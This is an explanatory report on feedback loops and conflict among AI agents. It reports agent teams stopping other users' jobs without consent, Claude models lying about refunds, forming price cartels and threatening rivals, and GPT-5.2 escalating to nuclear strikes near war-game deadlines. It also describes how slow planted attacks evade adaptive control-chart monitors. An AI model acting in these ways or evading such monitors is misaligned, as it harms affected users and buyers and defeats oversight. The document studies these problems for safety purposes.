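Teams of GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times a run, and Opus 5 never did. These large differences among recent models suggest that how often a model interferes depends on more than its capability. A Claude model judged whether the affected agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against people's.

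Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because it freed part of the budget for more valuable jobs. The group benefited even though the users whose jobs the agents stopped were worse off. Scoring only the group's results could therefore reward the kind of behavior that Anthropic counted as sabotage.

Adding a team leader improved results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. The leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own, instructed to get the most value from the budget. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when their leaders were also instructed to rank jobs by value, but the largest teams did not.

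### Which other remedies helped

In another setting, four users wanted their code changes merged before a release deadline, but there was too little time to test them all. Teams rarely handled the most valuable changes first. They did much better when every agent knew the release manager's priority order and a leader dropped the last change on the list. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order alone, so the order seems to have mattered more than the leader.

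A third setting was a fully booked clinic, where the agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. The agents often offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list instead. The most effective remedy was to instruct the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call.

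| Setting and model | Team | Coordinator | Team with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code release, Opus 5 | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Code release, Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% | 97% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

The code release figures are the share of the best possible value, and the clinic figures are the share of cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment. The comparison favors the teams, because the coordinators' results come from runs without the extra instructions.

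More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could send messages succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases, compared with 81.0 percent for teams that relied on shared patient notes and the calendar.

The fourth setting shows that a message can arrive and still have no effect. Groups of users asked their agents to arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In 94 to 99 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the message had reached the model's working context before the agent acted only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Groups met the request much more often when the message had reached the context in time.

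Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with different remedies. Rerunning them without a remedy succeeded in 45.5 percent of cases for Opus 5 and 30.3 percent for Sonnet 5. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rates to 73.1 and 62.3 percent.

The same check might help agents in a conflict like Anthropic's, where an explanation left in a file can end the conflict only if the other agents read it before they act again. A leader or a list of priorities would be harder to supply. In the budget and release settings, some tasks were worth more than others, so an agent could rank them. The three users who wanted Rust, Go and TypeScript had given their agents no such ranking, so a leader would have had to ask the users for one or choose a language itself.

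## Which signals reveal a loop, and when they mislead

The agents on Anthropic's server saw their work disappear, restored it and saw it disappear again. A setting that keeps returning to an earlier state is one of the easiest signs of a loop to detect, but it does not identify the cause. Getting better evidence requires more data, and getting the best evidence requires the agent to deliberately change its own behavior.

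### Patterns in the record

A program can detect *repeated states* by computing a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, after every change. If the codes alternate between two values, two programs may be undoing each other's changes. But a shop's web page that a timer switches between "open" and "closed" every day produces the same pattern. The check also misses loops whose content keeps changing, like the conversation between Ash and Flux.

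*Steady proportional growth* is more specific. If the loop gain is constant, the logarithm of the price rises by the same amount every round. For the book on flies, that amount was ln(1.2684), or about 0.238. Ordinary prices rarely move this evenly, so ten equal steps in a row would be good evidence that a program was setting the price, but they would not rule out a fixed schedule of increases. Some loops also grow differently or not at all: Overture's autobidders added a cent at a time, and the load in a retry storm can stay constant for hours.

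*Rising activity without progress*, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a shared job queue, shows waste, but not whether the systems are reacting to each other. Someone also has to define progress, which is easy for a job queue and hard for a conversation.

### Testing whether one series helps predict another

Statistical tests can go further by checking whether one system's past helps predict what the other does next. *Granger causality*, which takes its name from the economist Clive Granger, compares two forecasts of a series y:

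y(t+1) = c + a·y(t) + error

y(t+1) = c + a·y(t) + b·x(t) + error

A series x "Granger-causes" a series y if forecasts of y that include past values of x have reliably smaller errors than forecasts that leave them out. In a loop, each series should Granger-cause the other. The test needs two numerical series measured at the same regular times, and more often than the systems react. The relationship between the series also has to stay fairly stable during the measurements, and the standard version of the test detects only linear effects.

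*Transfer entropy* drops the assumption of linearity. It measures how much uncertainty about Y's next move disappears once X's past is known:

TE(X→Y) = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y and past X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose X switches a setting on or off at random, and Y copies X's last choice. Y's past does not help predict its next move, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. X's past removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from Y to X is 0.

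This flexibility requires much more data, because the analyst has to estimate how often every combination of past and next moves occurs. Two on/off series with one past step each have 8 combinations. With ten price levels instead of two states, there are 1,000, and using two past steps for each series raises that to 100,000.

In *Social Cue Detection and Analysis Using Transfer Entropy*, Jiang, Croft and Burke (2023) applied the measure to people handing over objects and following one another. The measure showed when and where information passed between them, which could help engineers design robots that respond to social cues.

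Both methods can indicate an influence that does not exist. If a wholesaler's price increase reaches one shop on Monday and another on Wednesday, the first shop's price will help predict the second's, even if neither shop looks at the other's price.

Both methods can also miss a loop in which two programs depend on each other completely. Profnath's next price was always about 1.2684 times its last one, so its own price history predicted it almost exactly. Adding bordeebook's price would not have improved the forecast, so both methods would have found no influence between the two programs.

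### Why watching is not enough

The booksellers' case is an extreme form of a general problem. Suppose an agent exchanges messages with a counterpart. Let y(t) be how far the counterpart's message rate is from normal in round t, in percent, and let u(t) be the same for the agent. The counterpart follows the rule

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

Here a is the part of a deviation that carries over by itself, and b is the counterpart's response to the agent. If b is zero, there is no loop. Now suppose the agent always sends less when the counterpart sends more, so that u = −k·y. Substituting this into the rule gives

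y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + noise

The agent can learn only the combined number a − bk from the record. Suppose k is 0.5 and the combined number is 0.6. If a is 0.6 and b is zero, the counterpart settles on its own and the agent's restraint makes no difference. But if a is 1.1 and b is 1, only the agent's restraint prevents a runaway. With more rounds, the agent could estimate the 0.6 more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which case it was in. If it wrongly assumed the first and stopped holding back, it could start a runaway.

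### Adding a small random variation

The agent can solve this problem by adding a random number v(t) to its usual action in every round. The counterpart's rule then becomes

y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + b·v(t) + noise

Nothing else in the system influences v, so if v helps predict the counterpart's next move, the counterpart must be responding to the agent. The standard error of the estimate of b, its typical distance from the true value, is approximately

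noise size / (variation size × √T)

where T is the number of rounds. With noise of 5 percent, a variation of 1 percent and 100 rounds, this gives 5 / (1 × 10), or 0.5. If b is really 1, the estimate will be between 0.5 and 1.5 about two-thirds of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the agent would fail to detect the response in about half of such tests.

| Size of variation | Rounds for a standard error of 0.25 | Rounds for a standard error of 0.1 |
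|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 2,500 |
| 2% | 100 | 625 |
| 5% | 16 | 100 |

At one round a day, 2,500 rounds take almost seven years. At ten rounds a second, they take about four minutes.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proves a version of this formula for programs whose predictions may change the data they read later. For example, a search engine might feature results that a program classifies as news. More people then click on them, and the extra clicks raise the program's estimate of the probability that they are news. Today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, with or without a loop, so the correlation doesn't show that there is one.

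The researchers also show how to run the test in fewer rounds by subtracting the part of the next value that can be predicted from the current one. Only the remainder then counts as noise. If this halves the noise, the test needs a quarter as many rounds.

In the main trial, the researchers added artificial feedback to historical data from a search engine's prediction program. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. This shows the method can work on realistic data, but the trial did not include a naturally occurring loop.

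The random variation also has to stay secret. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes giving other engineering teams only the altered predictions, never the originals. A team that could see the originals might use them instead, and the test would then miss that team's influence. The same method can expose "rogue" uses of a prediction, ones its makers did not know about.

Because Bordeebook's pricing rule had almost no noise, Profnath could have detected the loop by holding its own price for a single day, without random variation or 100 rounds.

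### Pulses on a shared internet link

An agent often does not know how long a counterpart takes to react, so it is hard to match a response to the change that caused it. *Elasticity Detection* (Goyal, Narayan and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem for computers that share an internet connection. Their program, Nimbus, tests whether the other traffic is *elastic*, meaning that it speeds up when there is spare capacity and slows down when there is not.

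The sender cannot see the other traffic directly, but it can estimate the amount:

other traffic = capacity × (rate sent / rate received) − rate sent

Suppose a sender transmits 40 megabits a second over a link that carries 100. If 32 of the 40 arrive each second, the total demand must be 125, so the other traffic is 85. The sender then raises and lowers its rate five times a second while keeping the average the same. If the other traffic is elastic, it starts to rise and fall five times a second too.

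The researchers first tried to match the two series directly, but this worked poorly when the other traffic had a different reaction time. Looking for the rhythm works better because a delayed response still repeats five times a second. Nimbus divides the strength of this rhythm by that of the strongest rhythm at nearby frequencies, and classifies the traffic as elastic if the ratio is at least 2. With five seconds of data, Nimbus was at least 85 percent accurate in a wide range of tests.

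The pulse test missed traffic that reacted slowly. Longer pulses could detect such traffic but might also congest the link. A negative result therefore rules out only responses fast enough to show up during the test.

If several senders run the test at once with the same rhythm, each detects the others' pulses and mistakes them for a response. Goyal and colleagues avoid this by having one sender pulse while the others watch for pulses. A sender that detects none starts pulsing with a small probability, so two rarely start together. Copies of one language model could easily have the same problem, since they may choose the same test at the same moment.

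### What a probe costs

A probe can cost money, though often less than it seems. Suppose a shop with no costs sells 20 − p items a day at a price of p dollars. Its best price is $10, which earns $100 a day. At $10.10 it earns $99.99, and at $11 it earns $99. The larger price change is ten times the size and costs a hundred times as much per day, but the test needs only a hundredth as many days, so the total cost is about the same. This holds only near the best price and only if the larger change does not alarm customers or rivals.

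Waiting to confirm a loop can do more harm. The price of the book on flies doubled every three days, so a 100-day test would have been useless. When a loop is growing quickly, an agent can de-escalate first and use the counterpart's response as the test. If the counterpart also de-escalates, as the seller bordeebook did on 19 April, the two are probably coupled.

The counterpart may also mistake a probe for an attack. On Anthropic's server, an agent could have stopped a rival's program to see whether it came back, but a saboteur would have done the same. The agent could have probed more safely by suspending its own program that kept shutting down the rival's. If the rival's interference then stopped, it was probably a reaction. If it continued, the rival might have been following its own instructions, or reacting too slowly for the change to show. During the pause, the agent might have lost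 some work, and a hostile rival could have taken advantage.

### How infants and robots test for a response

Psychologists call the ability to notice that something is responding to one's own actions *contingency detection*. In 1986, Javier Movellan and John Watson placed ten-month-old infants in front of a robot that did not look human. For some infants, the robot responded to what they did. Each of the others got a replay of the lights, sounds and turns from a matched infant's session, so only the responsiveness differed between the groups. Infants with the responsive robot made five times as many sounds as the others.

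Movellan's later paper, *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, describes a program that performs such a test as efficiently as possible. The program can make sounds and detect them. It ignores the moment when it hears itself, then compares how often it hears a sound shortly after its own with how often it hears one at other times. If the two rates differ, something is probably responding.

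The agent must therefore act at least once and also stay silent for a while. An agent that answers every message immediately has no record of what the counterpart does when it gets no reply.

A few responses can be enough to make it likely that someone is there. Suppose a sound occurs by chance in 10 percent of the periods after the program acts, but in 70 percent of them if someone is responding. If the program starts with a 1 percent probability that someone is there, the odds are 1 to 99. Each sound multiplies the odds by 7, so after three in a row they are 343 to 99, a probability of 78 percent.

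Movellan's program had a harder task because it was not given these rates in advance. It also started with a probability of 1 percent, and passed 50 percent at the fourth response, after about 30 seconds. It made a sound every 5.92 seconds on average, and one infant in the 1986 experiment made one every 5.83 seconds. Most people who watch the video think the infant had noticed the robot's responses by the third or fourth sound.

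Movellan concludes that the infant's timing was optimal. The match between infant and simulation is striking, but it is based on one infant, one simulation and only eleven intervals between sounds in total. *Detecting contingencies* (Butko and Movellan, 2010) shows that ordinary trial-and-error learning could produce such timing if the learner is rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty.

*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) notes that Butko and Movellan themselves thought the full calculation was probably impractical for a brain. It also describes a related experiment in which infants learn to move a mobile above their crib. A competing explanation for that result is that the infant and the mobile form a coupled system whose behavior changes abruptly, without the infant detecting anything. A change in behavior is therefore weak evidence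 that a participant has recognized a loop.

### Did Wikipedia's bots really fight?

The best-known search for loops between programs looked for repeated states. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied bots, the programs that Wikipedia's volunteers run to edit articles automatically, in 13 language editions over roughly the site's first ten years. The researchers hashed the full text of an article after every edit to find *reverts*, edits that undid someone's work by restoring an earlier version.

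On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other people 3 times. This difference does not show that bots conflict more, because they also make far more edits, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Reverts in both directions are stronger evidence, and they occurred in 46 percent of bot pairs with at least one revert, compared with 9 percent of such human pairs. Some exchanges lasted for years, and Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to help can end up in continuous disagreement.

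Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed this conclusion in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. In 93.9 percent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page. Half of the reverts undid edits more than 62 days old.

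The researchers then read individual cases to find out what the bots were doing. They identified more than 60 patterns in the notes that bots leave with their edits, used these to classify the full collection of reverts, and checked random samples by hand. Routine maintenance of links and redirects accounted for 95.8 percent. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 percent of the reverts, and at most 4 percent, were real conflicts.

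One of their examples shows how maintenance can look like a conflict between bots. A redirect is a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the right article. In February 2009, an editor added spaces to the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This undid Xqbot's edit, but both bots were running the same code and responding to title changes made by people.

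The two studies also counted replies differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on each page. Two bots that both maintain thousands of links will eventually undo each other's work on different pages. An encyclopedia-wide count makes this look like a conflict, even if neither bot ever replied to the other.

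Stricter rules would not have removed most of the false alarms. According to Geiger and Halfaker's figures, a detector would have flagged 30,642 reverts if it had counted only those where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert. Only 3,007 of these were identified conflicts, had the word "revert" in the bot's note, or did not fit any known type of maintenance, so at least 90 percent of the alarms would have been false.

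A few conflicts were real. In July 2016, a fault in CyberBot II made it remove parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, CyberBot II removed them again, and the two made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days. CyberBot II kept describing its edits in its notes as "rescuing" sources, so a detector that relied on the notes would have missed the problem. The developer fixed the fault soon after editors reported it.

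Geiger and Halfaker are more convincing about what most of the reverts were, because they examined what the bots were doing. Their percentages do not apply directly to the earlier study, since their data include a huge cleanup of links in 2013. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but they published their code and samples for others to check.

A rare conflict can still last a long time. Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form, FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form the next day. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) describes bots that reverted each other for years without human editors noticing. This is compatible with Geiger and Halfaker's finding that such cases were a tiny share of the total.

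### Agents that move together without a loop

Similar agents can act the same way even without a shared event like the renaming of an article. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

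When an agent sees 17 others make the same choice it did, timing can help it rule out that they copied it, because a copy has to come after the original and a reaction takes time. If two agents change course at the same instant, a common cause or a similar way of reasoning is more likely.

The mistake matters more when the shared choice is harmful. Anthropic also had agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The agents, which could communicate, all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. An agent that mistook this for retaliation might start punishing the others, which could create a real loop.

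The difference also affects the remedy. If one agent changes its behavior, a counterpart that is reacting to it should change too, but an agent that only reasons in the same way will carry on as before. Varying such agents' instructions or staggering their start times would help more.

### When most alarms are false

Real loops can be rare enough that even a good detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of loops and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless exchanges. For every 100,000 exchanges it checks, the results depend heavily on how common loops are:

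| Share of exchanges that are loops | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 200 | 475 | 4,975 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

The middle row uses Geiger and Halfaker's estimate that 0.5 percent of the bots' reverts were real conflicts. The share for language-model agents is unknown and probably varies a lot between settings.

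The agents can then run a perturbation test on the exchanges that raised an alarm. If the test had the same error rates as the detector, and its errors were independent of the detector's, it would confirm about 451 of the 475 loops and wrongly confirm about 249 of the 4,975 false alarms. The chance that a confirmed alarm is correct would rise from 9 to 64 percent, and the agents would need to probe only 5,450 exchanges instead of 100,000. Adding a second, similar passive check would help much less, because the maintenance work that caused false alarms in the first check would probably cause them in the second.

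The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the agent responds to an alarm. Waiting a minute before the next message does little harm if the alarm was false, but routers did much more harm when false alarms led them to cut off working routes for half an hour.

### Agents that change, and baselines that follow them

A detector that looks for unusual activity also needs a definition of normal. Factories have long used *control charts*, which track a measurement and raise an alarm when it moves too far from its past average. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts the method to groups of language-model agents. The adapted method monitors changes in a group's behavior and does not look specifically for loops, but a loop that changes what the agents do could trigger an alarm.

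A monitoring program asks every agent the same questions at regular intervals and converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning. It then reduces the differences between answers to a single value for the whole group at each step. The program raises an alarm if this value is outside

average of the reference period ± k × standard deviation of the reference period

where k is usually 2 or 3. A fixed baseline uses one early period permanently, while an adaptive baseline uses only the most recent steps.

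Helm and colleagues simulated five agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which learned from each other's answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning. With a baseline fixed at steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. The charted value stayed mostly within the limits when the baseline always covered the most recent 200 steps.

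The adaptive baseline had a different weakness. Starting at step 400, the researchers made one agent give a planted wrong answer increasingly often, until it did so 75 percent of the time. The chart clearly detected this increase when it took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the group's behavior, and the value again stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and did not recover.

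In a much larger simulation, which replaced the language models with simple rules, 100 such agents in a group of 100,000 spread the wrong answer to 57 percent of the others. The chart raised no more alarms than in runs without those agents.

Helm and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a sudden and lasting change raises the alarm rate only until the reference period contains nothing but data from after the change, and that a slow enough change can go undetected. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. The proof assumes that normal behavior has a constant average and spread. Their simulations showed the same weakness, even though that assumption did not hold in them.

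An adaptive baseline can miss a loop even when no one is trying to hide it. Suppose bordeebook had compared each day's price with the previous ten days and set its limits at three standard deviations. If the price had been flat before the climb, the chart would have raised an alarm every day for the first week. The alarms would then have stopped, because recent prices were rising so fast that each new price was less than three standard deviations above their average. The price would still have been below $1,000 at that point, and the alarms would not have returned as it rose to $23.7 million.

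An alarm with a fixed baseline would have stayed on, but any real and lasting increase in the book's value would also have set it off. Comparing the price with those of the used copies would have avoided both problems, because the used prices were outside the loop but could still have risen with the book's real value.

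## Whether de-escalation can be trained and tested in simulation

An agent that detects a loop has to back off soon enough to stop the loop from growing, but not so easily that the other side can take advantage. Developers can try to teach this balance through instructions or training, then test the result in simulation. For one simple game, theory specifies exactly how forgiving an agent should be.

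### How one mistake echoes

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect (betray each other). If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players earn 3 points each per round until one makes a mistake. Suppose A defects by accident in round 10. B copies the defection in round 11, A copies B's in round 12, and so on. Each player then alternates between earning 5 points and 0, an average of 2.5 per round.

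Only another mistake can end this exchange. It is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both players defecting, and mutual defection also lasts until someone makes a mistake. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter both defecting:

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who chose their moves by coin toss would earn the same. Rarer mistakes do not raise the long-run average, because the next mistake, which might repair the damage, also takes longer to arrive. In the two-number model, the loop gain is 1, so a single defection never fades on its own.

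*Generous tit-for-tat*, which Nowak and Sigmund named in 1992, lowers the loop gain by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects. If each player forgives with probability g, each defection triggers another with probability 1 − g. When g is one-third, a mistake leads to an average of 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ... = 2 further defections before cooperation resumes. If each player makes a mistake once in 100 moves, two generous players average 2.97 points per move.

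More forgiveness would end the echo sooner, but it would also make deliberate defection profitable. Suppose a player defects once and then cooperates again. The defection earns 5 points instead of 3. In the next round, the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the defector then gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting pays if

2 > 3 × (1 − g), which means g > 1/3

| Chance of forgiving | Further defections after one mistake | Points for defecting every other round | Points for always defecting |
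|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.67 |

Steady cooperation earns 3 points, and an exploiter can only match that if players forgive one-third of defections. This limit depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5, players could safely forgive two-thirds of defections.

Agents outside such games rarely know the payoffs, and they may misjudge whether another agent has defected. The agents on Anthropic's server mistook a colleague's ordinary work for sabotage, and a rule for how often to forgive sabotage would not have corrected that belief.

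### Prompting for restraint in a war game

The simplest way to make a language model more restrained is to change its settings or instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried both in a war game designed by Rivera and colleagues. One model plays all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chooses from 27 kinds of action, each with an escalation score from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the original study, all five models escalated.

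Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate quickly. They varied its temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and then tried three short additions to the prompt. The first contained advice from research on escalation. In the other two, they told the model to write private thoughts before acting, in one case about balancing its goals against risk and in the other about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

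| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Advice about escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflection on goals and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Either the lowest temperature or the prompt to reflect on de-escalation reduced violent escalation by more than 80 percent. No nuclear attacks occurred with the reflection prompt, but they had already been rare, at 0.08 per nation in each run, or about six across all ten runs. Ten runs without an attack are also compatible with a true risk of up to about 26 percent per run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

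The prompt to reflect on de-escalation slowed the escalation, but the nations still became more hostile as the game went on. With the prompt, the average score on the last day was 6.5, more than twice the average for the whole game.

Lowering the temperature may have helped because one extreme action can outweigh many peaceful ones, and a less random model chooses unlikely actions less often. If so, the same change could increase escalation by a model whose most likely response is to retaliate.

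Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. It used one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. The same model played all eight nations with the same settings, so the results do not show what happens when an agent instructed to show restraint faces one without those instructions.

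### Restraint that ended with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put different models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender, scored −95, to all-out nuclear war, scored 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

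GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline. Its highest score per game had a median of 175, which is in the range of nuclear threats but well below 450, where the use of nuclear weapons starts. In the games with a deadline, the median was 900, and GPT-5.2 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game.

GPT-5.2 had also lost games because of its restraint. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, which often described it as a bluffer in their private assessments. With a deadline, it won six of eight. Rewarding a model only for winning such games would therefore probably teach it to escalate, at least when time was running out.

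In one game, GPT-5.2 built up a record of restraint over 18 turns. In turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose an extended nuclear campaign with a score of 725. Someone who stopped the test after turn 18 would have rated the model as restrained.

Payne wrote each deadline into a particular scenario, so the study cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story. GPT-5.2 also never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war (1,000 on the game's scale). The game included random accidents that replaced an action with a more extreme one, and these raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, so the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. Tit-for-tat players face the same problem when one of them makes a mistake.

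No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 possible actions. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 percent of their moves. Every game had a winner, which may have made conceding look pointless. This result may not carry over to a loop between two business agents, where both sides can often gain by stopping.

The models could reflect in every turn, as in Elbaum and Panter's best-performing version, but Payne did not instruct them to look for ways to de-escalate. That difference may explain part of the contrast. Reflection alone did not reliably prevent escalation. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and in the same turn it raised its score to 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

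Prompts can also help a model with the different task of calming people down. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a test of instructions to acknowledge feelings, avoid blame and ask questions before giving advice. The test used 500 short conversations about everyday conflicts. With the most resistant simulated users, the share of conversations that escalated fell from 64 to 56 percent for one assistant and from 84 to 76 percent for another. Language models played the users and judged the outcomes. The users were angry about someone else, so the assistant had no stake in the conflict, and the results provide little evidence about two agents whose own tasks conflict.

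### Training with a partner that also learns

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning can change the model itself by making actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. But standard methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. In any given round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two agents trained this way usually end up defecting.

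*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method, known as LOLA, that takes the partner's learning into account. Let a and b be the settings of learners A and B, and let V be A's expected reward. An ordinary learner adjusts a to increase

V(a, b)

A LOLA learner adjusts a to increase

V(a, b + Δb)

where Δb is the change that A expects B to make in its next learning step. Since Δb depends on a, A can choose settings that lead B to learn something useful to A.

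For example, suppose A cooperates after every cooperation and forgives 90 percent of defections. B gains 2 points from a single defection and loses an average of 0.3 points in the next round, so it learns to defect. If A forgives only 20 percent, B loses an average of 2.4 points instead and learns to cooperate. An ordinary learner would consider only how retaliation works against B's present strategy, but LOLA also counts the benefit of changing that strategy.

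In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat and cooperated, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected. But LOLA needs a model of how its partner learns, and the calculation becomes impractical for large networks.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than expected. The method adds one term to ordinary training:

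A's total advantage so far × B's advantage from the current action

If the game has gone better than expected for agent A, training strengthens A's actions that benefit its partner, B. If it has gone worse, training strengthens actions that hurt B. A learns to return good and bad treatment and does not need access to B's settings. In several games, including a negotiation and a shared harvest, agents trained this way cooperated while resisting exploitation.

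*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models. The models tended to cooperate at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them opportunistic enough to exploit more advanced commercial models. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned higher joint rewards and still resisted exploitation by greedy partners.

These results show that training can produce conditional cooperation, but the games leave out much of what makes feedback loops hard to handle. The agent already knows that it has a partner, when each round starts and what each outcome is worth, so it never has to work out whether anything is reacting to it. Influencing a partner's learning also works only if the partner learns. A repricing program that always charges 1.27 times the competitor's price will keep doing so however an agent rewards or punishes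 it.

No one appears to have published work on directly training a language model to recognize and end a feedback loop with another automated system. The closest evidence from a commercial model is about a related skill, resisting agents that try to cheat.

### Training against scammers, and its side effects

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI, the model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and some of the suppliers are dishonest. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing businesses and can message each other.

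According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It later found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other unwanted behavior, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8. In a simulation, the new model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, had lied about paying refunds, formed price cartels and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did not lie or seek power in these ways. However, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and the prices it negotiated were about twice as high.

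Opus 4.8 still formed cartels after Anthropic removed the training, though less often. In one run, it agreed to coordinate prices with two competitors and raised its main drinks prices by about 34 percent. It also repeatedly threatened rivals with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices. Anderson therefore slightly overstates the change by writing, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that the lies, cartels and threats disappeared.

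A test that counted only price wars would have given this behavior a good score, because the cartel avoided price wars while buyers paid higher prices.

The comparison between the two models is also not a controlled experiment. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its working memory filled more often and the software replaced older material with a summary. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Some of Opus 4.8's losses may therefore have come from details dropped in the summaries rather than from the missing training.

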